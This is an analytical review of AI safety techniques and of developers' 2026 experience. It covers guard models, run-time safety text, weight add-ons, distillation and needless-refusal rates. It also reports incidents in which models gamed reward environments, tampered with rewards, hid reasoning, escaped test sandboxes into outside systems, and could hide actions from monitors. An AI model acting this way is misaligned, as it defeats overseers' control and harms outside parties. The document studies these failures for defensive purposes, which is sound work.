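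The charter model was also poor at following rules that its later training did not demonstrate. That training covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the largest model complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. This improvement is hardly enough for rules that matter, and it was smaller when the documents only described those two clauses, without worked examples. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes early training will cover situations developers cannot demonstrate.

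Baines and colleagues based their methods on what developers have published, and they warn that leading companies may do better in private. They tested only midtraining, so their results do not contradict Minder's finding that values last better when training includes them from the start. Nobody has yet run the same stress test on a large model trained that way.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. On a 26-billion-parameter model, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning did. This finding is the most relevant to future agents, because developers rely on reinforcement learning to make models pursue goals over many steps. In a version where the model reasoned before answering, it often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but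 then picked the profitable ship.

The charter model trained on the 164 profitable examples still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained without them. A developer who only asked the two models about their principles could not have told which one would follow the charter.

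## Experiments on adding a ready-made safety component to another model

Many projects start from a model someone else trained, or have finished training their own and can't afford to retrain it. They can still adopt a safety component from outside. It might be text supplied to the model at run time, a guard model that screens its inputs and outputs, a small add-on to its weights, or retraining on the behaviour of a safer model. These options are listed in order of how much they change the model, from least to most.

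Adding each safety component imposes a safety tax in lost capability, extra computation and engineering time. The model loses capability when it gives wrong answers that the unmodified model would have got right, or refuses harmless requests. The extra computation may be needed once, for training, or on every request. Engineers have to fit the component to the model and test the result, then do both again when the developer changes the model.

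### Text added at run time

The easiest component to add is a reminder to behave responsibly, which the developer wraps around each request. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, tested one as a baseline for their own method. On Vicuna, an older model with weak safety training, the reminder cut the success rate of one automated attack from 96% to 40% and of another from 76% to 36%. It also cut accuracy on school mathematics from 21.5% to 11.4%. On the same problems, the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 81.5% to 69.1%, while Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, lost less than half a percentage point. A reminder of a few sentences can therefore make a model much less accurate on ordinary tasks, and a developer can't tell how much less without testing the particular model.

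*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds a different text to each request. A guard model with 4 billion parameters reads the request first and blocks it if it looks clearly unsafe. Otherwise, the guard puts a risk report of about 28 tokens in front of the request and passes both to the main model. In a slower version, an AI agent investigates the request with several tools and writes a report that averages 186 to 303 tokens, depending on which model runs the agent.

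The table gives the attack success rates for the reasoning version of Qwen3 on one set of harmful requests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent.

| How the attacker disguises the request | No defence | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that lend it false authority | 82% | 20% | 7% |
| A puzzle from which the model rebuilds it | 98% | 67% | 1% |
| A story, in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% |
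| A story, over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% |
| An attack aimed at the model's reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% |

The short version failed in one case, in which a user asked for help with an "educational framework" about how thieves steal and exploit personal information. The guard reported no risk, and the main model praised the user's work as ethically sound. When the DeepSeek agent marked the same request as suspicious, the main model became cautious.

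Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, so some of the remaining successes may have been harmless answers. Because the defended results also include blocked requests, they don't separate the effect of the report from the effect of blocking. The study measured only attack success and harmfulness, not needless refusals.

### How a guard model works

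A guard model scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. Developers usually make one by training a small language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-refusal rate.

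Anthropic's current design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, works in two stages.

1. While the main model writes, a probe reads its internal activity. The probe is only a weighted sum of the numbers that the network has already computed, converted into a probability of harm.
2. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
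3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate guard made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the guard, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

False alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag at that stage leads to a second check, not a refusal. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate guard. It also uses very little computation. For a main model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

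The probe's results also agree with the guard's less than two separate guards' results agree, so combining the probe and the guard catches attacks that one of them alone would miss. Bowman's plan of layered audits needs tests like these, which fail on different inputs.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, which is an upper limit on the false-refusal rate because some of those requests were presumably dangerous. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

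The computing needed for a guard has fallen a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier guard added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The new system needs 3.5% of the computing that Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design used. If that version needed as much computing as the original, the new guard adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two measurements involved different main models.

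The developer ran these tests on its own product, and the guard covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary conversations come near those subjects, so a low refusal rate is much easier to achieve.

### Guards in outside tests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 publicly available guards on a much wider range of subjects, using 1,993 English and Chinese requests, 57% of them unsafe. PolyGuard-8B was the best at judging requests, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.11% of the safe ones. Some popular guards did far worse. When attackers disguised requests with simple codes, even the best guards became unreliable at judging the answers. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

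Even a low false-refusal rate blocks many harmless requests on a large public service. If the service receives one million harmless requests a day, a 0.5% rate blocks 5,000 of them. Anthropic's upper limit of 0.05% would block 500, and PolyGuard's 9.11% would block 91,100, though ordinary requests are easier to judge than those in Wu's test set.

Suppose the same service also receives 100 dangerous requests a day and its guard catches 90 of them. At a false-refusal rate of 0.5%, the guard blocks 5,090 requests, and about 98% of those are harmless. At 0.05%, about 85% are still harmless. When dangerous requests are this rare, a developer who wants to ban or report the people who sent the blocked requests needs another check.

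Published false-refusal rates vary widely with the test. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, a widely used guard from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless requests, or 1.83%. *0%, 45%, or 99%: A Guardrail's Own Share of the Refusals It Is Credited With* (2026) describes a guard that blocked 76–81% of harmless requests chosen to be as hard as possible to tell from harmful ones. A guard's benefit is also hard to measure, because the main model would have refused many attacks anyway. Evaluators have to test the main model alone to find out what the guard contributes.

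A false alarm can make an agent fail a whole task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on AI systems that carry out physical tasks step by step. An agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a guard, 59.20% with the guard that interfered least, and 45.15% with a guard that raised false alarms on 26.76% of its checks. Giving this last guard the agent's camera image reduced its false alarm rate to 18.12%, but adding the image also made guards miss more attacks.

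### A small add-on to the weights

A developer can change a model's behaviour without retraining all of its weights. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each large table of weights *W* and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product the model adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, the add-on has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The developer can store the add-on as a small file and remove it at any time.

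SafeDecoding uses such an add-on in an unusual way. Its designers train a LoRA version of the model, called the expert, to refuse harmful requests, then mix the expert's word choices with the original model's. If the original gives a token the probability *p*ₒ and the expert gives it *p*ₑ, the system uses

*p* = *p*ₒ + α(*p*ₑ − *p*ₒ)

where α sets the expert's influence. Suppose the original model is 90% likely to begin an answer by complying and the expert only 2%. With α at 0.9 the mixture complies 10.8% of the time, and with α at 0.1 it complies 81.2% of the time. At α = 1 the system is simply the model with its add-on switched on.

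Shen and colleagues tested SafeDecoding as a competitor to their own method, so their results may understate its effectiveness. On Vicuna, it reduced the success rates of the two automated attacks from 96% to 0% and from 76% to 4%. When the attacker supplied the first ten tokens of the answer, it reduced the success rate only from 66.7% to 65.8%, as one would expect of a safety measure that mainly changes how an answer begins.

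Adding the safety component substantially reduced mathematics accuracy, from 21.5% to 10.5% on Vicuna, from 81.5% to 68.7% on Llama and from 93.2% to 82.3% on Qwen3. Qwen3 already had good safety training, and the component made it more vulnerable to several attacks, with the success rate of one kind rising from 6% to 14%. A developer who adds a safety component to a model that doesn't need it can evidently make the model both less safe and worse at mathematics.

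Shen's own method uses a separate model with about 1 billion parameters as the expert and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. The main model first rates the request for risk, which sets α to 0.9 or 0.1. At each token, the system measures how much the two models disagree and adds this to a running total that fades over time. It brings in the expert only when the total passes a threshold, so the main model alone produces most of a harmless answer.

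This method worked better. The ten-token attack on Vicuna succeeded 4.9% of the time, and mathematics accuracy was 17.8% on Vicuna, 78.8% on Llama and 93.3% on Qwen3. But the method caused more needless refusals. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered properly fell from 60.0% to 45.1% on Qwen3 and from 79.2% to 65.0% on Vicuna. Shen and colleagues write that the method does not increase false rejection, but their figures show that it does compared with no defence.

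One expert can work with several larger models if they share its token vocabulary, while a LoRA add-on fits only the model its developer trained it for.

### Retraining on a safer model's judgments

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether other models could acquire the durable refusals of SafeLM, which Maini's team pretrained for safety, without repeating that pretraining.

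They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Normally a small student copies the abilities of a large teacher. Here the teacher was small and not very capable, and the students were to copy only its safety. The method is on-policy, meaning that the student learns from answers it wrote itself:

1. The student receives a prompt from SafeLM's safety-pretraining data and writes two answers of up to 256 tokens each.
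2. At every token, SafeLM reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to SafeLM's.
4. The student also trains on ordinary sample conversations, some of them about safety, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. The distillation gets 70% of the weight and the conversations 30%.

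If the student gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the teacher gives it *q*(*v*), the quantity to reduce at each position is

Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

When student and teacher had the same vocabulary, the team summed this over the student's 16 most likely tokens. Suppose there are only two options, and the student complies with probability 0.6 and the teacher with probability 0.01. The sum is about 2.09. If training lowers the student's probability to 0.05, the sum falls to about 0.04. The penalty is largest where the student assigns high probability to something the teacher would almost never write.

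The student models were SmolLM2, which has the same size and design as SafeLM but ordinary pretraining, and two larger Llama models. The team compared each with a copy that had received only ordinary safety post-training. They measured how often attacks succeeded on four sets of harmful requests, before and after training the models further on school mathematics. They also measured the models' ability on four general tests.

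| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | Attack success after it | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion), ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, distilled | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), ordinary safety training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2, distilled | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
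| Llama 3 (8 billion), ordinary safety training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3, distilled | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

One way to measure how much safety carried over is the share of the gap between the ordinary result and SafeLM's that distillation closed for each student. For SmolLM2 this is (14.2 − 5.2)/(14.2 − 0.8), or 67%. It is about 40% for the smaller Llama and 30% for the larger one. Both Llama models come from a different family, so the drop from 67% may be due more to design than to size. Still, the trend is discouraging for using a small safe model to fix a very large one.

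Both unusual features of the method were necessary. When the team replaced SafeLM with a teacher that had only ordinary safety post-training, SmolLM2's attack rate after the mathematics training was 15.8%. When SmolLM2 learned from answers that SafeLM had written, the rate was 15.5%. Both versions had looked safe before the mathematics training, but both ended up slightly worse than the copy with no distillation. Shang and colleagues attribute the second result to SafeLM's answers, which contain few examples of how to leave a dangerous path because SafeLM rarely starts down one. A student that writes its own answers does start down such paths, and the teacher corrects it there.

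A further problem with passing safety between model families is that two models may split text into tokens differently. One may treat a long word as a single token where the other uses two. Matching tokens by position then compares unrelated pieces of text. With this method, the smaller Llama had an attack rate of 23.6%, worse than with ordinary safety training. The figures in the table instead come from a method that first groups tokens covering the same stretch of text.

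### Where the transfer failed, and what it cost

The benefit disappeared under hostile training. The team replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful requests. With no harmful data, attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time on the distilled SmolLM2 and 38.4% on the ordinary copy. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two were about equally unsafe, whereas attacks on SafeLM itself succeeded only 23.2% of the time with 20% harmful data. The students had learned much of SafeLM's behaviour but did not acquire whatever made it hard to remove.

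The method worked on a model that handles images, although SafeLM reads only text. After that model was trained further on science questions, attacks on it succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a copy with ordinary safety training. The model lost very little ability.

In another test, the team used a teacher whose makers had removed dangerous biology from its pretraining data. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model that already had this knowledge. After distillation and further mathematics training, it correctly answered 32.0% of questions about hazardous biology, compared with 36.3% for a copy treated with a standard method for erasing knowledge. Guessing among the four answers would score 25%. But the distilled model solved only 17.9% of school mathematics problems before that further training, compared with 32.5% for the other copy.

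In the main experiments, measured ability barely fell. SafeLM's own low score is weak evidence that safety pretraining reduces ability, because SmolLM2's developers trained their model separately and it differs from SafeLM in more than safety data. Maini's team found no such gap in its own comparison.

Needless refusals are a bigger worry, since Shang and colleagues did not measure whether their students picked up SafeLM's tendency to refuse too much. They also do not report computing time. To use the method, a developer needs access to the student's weights, the teacher's full probabilities and the safety-pretraining prompts. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher they had for refusals, so the results may depend on its peculiarities.

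### Comparing the costs

| Option | Lost capability | Computing cost | Engineering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text at run time | From almost none to 12 points in mathematics for a plain reminder | A few extra tokens per request, plus a guard or agent if it writes reports | Least, and works on a model the developer can reach only through the internet |
| Guard model | Wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of requests in Anthropic's narrow test, about 9% in Wu's broad one | About 24% per request for Anthropic's 2025 guard, perhaps 1% for the 2026 one | Little for a separate guard; a probe needs access to the main model's internal activity |
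| Add-on or small expert | 11 to 13 points in mathematics for SafeDecoding; at most 4 for Shen's method, but more needless refusals | A short training run, then a second model beside the first | Training and tuning for each model or family |
| Distillation | Little or none on ability tests; needless refusals unmeasured | One training run, then nothing extra per request | Most: data, a suitable teacher and full access to the student |

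The cheapest choice depends on how much traffic a model gets and how long the developer keeps it. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a day running its model, and distillation would cost $50,000 once. A guard that adds 23.7% to the running cost would cost $2,370 a day, so distillation would be cheaper after about three weeks. A guard that adds 0.8% would cost $80 a day, so distillation would be cheaper only after 625 days, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model and have to distil again. These prices are invented, but the cost of guards has fallen enough to reverse the comparison for many companies.

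The options also differ in how easily users can remove them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out a guard, a reminder or a removable add-on, but safety behavior distilled into the weights stays there until somebody trains it away. A company that keeps its weights private has less need of that durability and may want to use several of these components at once.

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that a safety method that could easily be added late would change his mind. A separate guard comes close to this for the narrow task of blocking dangerous answers. A project can add a guard within days of finishing a model, so *d*, the lead time a safety method needs before completion, is nearly zero.

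### Harmful answers and harmful aims

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a system gives a user something harmful on request. Few tests of such components examine what the system itself is trying to do. A guard or a run-time report does not change the model's weights, so the model is still disposed to pursue the same things, and the component can only limit what gets through. The robot experiments come closer to testing a system's own aims because the system acts, but a person still gives the harmful instruction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of their method over long tasks is unclear.

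A guard could in principle check for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wu and colleagues found that most guards classified reasoning less accurately than requests or answers. The guard that did best on reasoning missed 13.65% of unsafe reasoning and wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe reasoning. The guards were also checking for dangerous subjects, which a plan to mislead a supervisor might not mention.

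Distillation is more likely to change a system's aims, because it changes the weights that produce its decisions. An informative experiment would test whether students of a teacher pretrained on reflections about values, like the models Minder's team made, choose differently in unfamiliar dilemmas. SafeLM can correct a larger student partly because a few words are enough to show that an answer is turning into instructions for a crime. But a small teacher would have much more trouble judging one step of a long plan if the student understood the plan better than the teacher did.

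The biology experiment avoids this difficulty because a model can't use dangerous knowledge it lacks, whether for a user's purposes or its own. A developer can therefore remove the knowledge without knowing the model's goals. This only works for knowledge that someone has thought to remove and that the model can't work out again or look up.

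## What developers' experience shows about early and late safety work

Most of the models in these experiments were far smaller than the ones companies sell. The developers of the largest models also publish accounts of faults in their own systems and what they did about them. Nobody trained a second copy of the same model without the repair, so the accounts can't show how much the repair achieved. The accounts also cover only the faults that companies noticed and chose to disclose. They are better evidence of when developers discover faults and how hard the faults are to fix at that point.

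### MIRI's attempt to finish the theory first

MIRI ran the longest trial of the theory-first approach. From about 2013, it focused on mathematics that it expected any safe self-improving AI to need.

One problem concerned trust between an AI and its successor. Suppose an AI approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well, and the successor also acts only on what it can prove. The first AI then has to know in advance that whatever the successor proves is true. This requirement conflicts with Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, which states that if a system can prove "if *X* is provable in this system, then *X* is true", it can already prove *X*. A system that could prove in advance that all its proofs lead to true conclusions could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found only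 partial solutions.

MIRI had more success with uncertainty about mathematics. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which sets prices for mathematical statements as a betting market would. A price of 0.7 means a 70% probability that the statement is true. They proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm is much too slow to run on real problems.

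Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, although its technical advisers were not impressed by the papers they reviewed. In 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher thought highly of MIRI's work on logical induction. That year MIRI also began a second line of research that involved more programming, and it kept most of it unpublished. In December 2020 MIRI announced that this effort had largely failed.

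By January 2024 MIRI ranked policy first among its priorities, public communication second and research third. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The team working on its older mathematical questions left the institute that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to the public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

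The absence of a finished theory is weak evidence that nobody could produce one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such a theory is a dead end, or that it is possible but a group of MIRI's size had only a 20% chance of completing it by 2024. Failure was certain in the first case and 80% likely in the second, so the failure should raise this person's confidence in the first only from 50% to about 56%.

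The judgment of MIRI's leaders counts for more, because they knew the unpublished work and badly wanted it to succeed. They concluded that the research would take more time than was left, not that it was impossible. MIRI never had more than a few dozen employees, which was small for its task, but a larger staff might not have helped much, because proofs about self-trust seem to be serial work.

The clearest weakness of the early work was its limited relevance. Much of the mathematics was about an AI that reasons by proof and rewrites its own code, but the industry went on to build trained networks. Karnofsky and Amodei, who had doubts in 2011, were largely right on this point. MIRI's concepts have lasted better than its theorems. A 2015 MIRI paper introduced "corrigibility" as a technical term, and developers now test whether their models accept correction. Early theory helped later researchers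 more by identifying what to look for than by providing a method, which is roughly how Ord thought early work was useful.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers who worked without a theory had to find faults by testing. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises in "environments", each with a task, some tools and a way of scoring the result. If the scoring has a loophole, training rewards the model for using it.

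Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first three cases below. The others come from OpenAI's statements and press reports.

| Case in 2026 | Where the fault came to light | What the company changed | Time lost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | During RL | Returned to an earlier version of the model and altered the environments | Three days of training | None announced |
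| Anthropic, April | In a backlog of flawed environments | Rebuilt the system for making and reviewing them | About a month with no changes to environments | None announced |
| Anthropic, summer | In cybersecurity tests of new models | Added a monitor to higher-risk environments | Several weeks for those environments | METR agreed to investigate the incidents |
| OpenAI, July | In internal use | Wrote new tests and began monitoring whole tasks | Access paused, then partly restored | None announced |
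| OpenAI, August | In a cybersecurity test, and in early results for the next model | Isolated training more strictly and monitored more of it | Two weeks of RL, longer for the largest run | See the September review |
| OpenAI, September | In work with a research model | Cut frontier training off from the internet | 11 days | METR and Redwood Research found more flaws |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests before release | Held the model back | No October release | None announced |

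### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's February repair took little work because the company noticed the fault within days. Its model Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic resumed training from a version saved before the model had picked up either habit, much as Bowman's bumpers plan recommends. Bowman had used Claude 3.7 as his example of such repairs, but Anthropic now writes that it detected that model's tendency to cheat only late in training.

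By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from loopholes to broken tasks. In some cases, automated monitors had already flagged the problem, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

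Anthropic then ran an experiment that is the closest thing to a comparison group in these cases. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that a model could cheat in. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that learning to cheat on tasks can lead to much worse behaviour. It doesn't measure what the April freeze achieved, because training only on flawed environments is far worse than training on a normal mix. Anthropic suspects that its work in the spring prevented more serious incidents, but it has no way to check.

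The spring work did not prevent every problem. In tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic first described three such incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but withdrew that description after a longer study. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

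In the study, adding more alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not used. In a simulation of the worst incident, newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the model involved in the original incident. Late-stage training therefore seems to have helped, but a 30% rate is still far too high.

The other finding is that the same error can mislead both a model and a check on it, which is a problem for plans that rely on layers of checks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught the incident reliably.

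### OpenAI's long-running models and Astra

OpenAI's first case involved a model trained to work on a single problem for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and gave users more control over it before restoring some access. It presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from what goes wrong.

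Thezvi was glad that OpenAI had paused access but drew a different lesson. He argued that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch removes a visible fault, so a growing share of the remaining faults are hidden. Yudkowsky had objected to the same habit in 2013. The July case fits both readings, since OpenAI fixed the faults it found but nobody knows which others, if any, remain.

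The August pause came after OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Early evidence had also suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week halt to RL on models intended for release, with the largest planned run on hold for longer. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL and internal use and had not covered every run that used tools. The new monitoring system works in stages, much like Anthropic's two-stage guard. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it monitors.

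Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research presumably cost more. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests. One test gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and a planted opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but if there were 100 runs, for example, Astra's true rate could still be about 3%. OpenAI designed the test around the Hugging Face incident, so it measures whether a known fault was fixed.

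The results also can't show which stage of training produced the improvement, because OpenAI made all of its changes in the same model. The changes it lists range from the composition of Astra's pretraining data to the grading of its answers during RL.

On 1 September OpenAI praised Astra for staying within the scope its users authorised. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it seems to have thought post-training could still fix the fault without repeating pretraining. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back until it meets the company's standards.

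This is the best example in the record of a pre-release check working as intended. It also shows that success with one model did not automatically carry over to the next, even though both were part of the same company's series.

OpenAI paused training in September for a separate reason. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before resuming, the company had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

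The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities at OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

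### From checks before release to checks before training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In AI, such requirements have usually applied at release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and required them during development as well only for models with "Critical" capability.

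On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines that would make safety cases part of frontier RL runs. A developer would then have to argue that a training run is safe before starting it, rather than waiting until the finished model is about to be sold. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would support such a case by cleaning up training tasks, penalising cheating, and stopping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. They would also limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, keep records that nobody can alter, and have an alarm that pauses a run automatically.

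OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines did not cover internal or public deployment. By 18 November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

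A safety case is hard to make before training because the model does not exist yet, and nobody can calculate what goals a network will learn the way an aircraft designer can calculate how a wing will behave. OpenAI in effect accepts this in its November account. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. An early safety case is therefore mostly an argument that isolation and monitoring will contain the model. It requires developers to produce evidence sooner, but it does not help them solve the alignment problem sooner.

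Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. In August, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After its stock-market debut in November, it postponed the pretraining from that month to January. Amodei, now its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

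Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. They are improving the pretraining data and RL environments. Before using major new algorithms in training, Anthropic is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models. This is safety work at the design stage, which Yudkowsky asked for, although Anthropic still uses the basic technique he distrusted.

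These delays are the first real figures for testing his 2001 forecast that safety would slow a project only a little. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes the proposal, which would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

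So the forecast looks too optimistic about time, at least for companies this close together. But some of the time went to late repairs. OpenAI spent much of August isolating research systems that it had built without enough isolation. Isolating them from the beginning might have taken less time, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

### Automated researchers and Karnofsky's forecast

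Karnofsky predicted in 2011 that better tools would eventually make early safety research moot. The most direct test of this so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, one at a time, including deception, power-seeking, cheating on rewards and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

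Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel.

1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chooses a method and describes it in a short paper.
2. A monitor inspects the code. It rejects any method that copies behaviour from a stronger model or uses the test data.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
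4. A separate program scores the result and posts it for all five agents, and the cycle starts again. It continues for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such figures, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero.

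According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each would cost about $128, not counting the chips, while paying a researcher $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $1,200.

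Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Each researcher submitted one idea and never saw how it did, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. An error of that size could not explain the difference on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and human ideas closed 20% on average. It matters more in the comparison with the best human idea on deception, which the agents beat by a much smaller margin. Chen and colleagues therefore also used an open-ended audit that had played no part in choosing the winners, and the agents' methods improved on the untreated models in almost every case.

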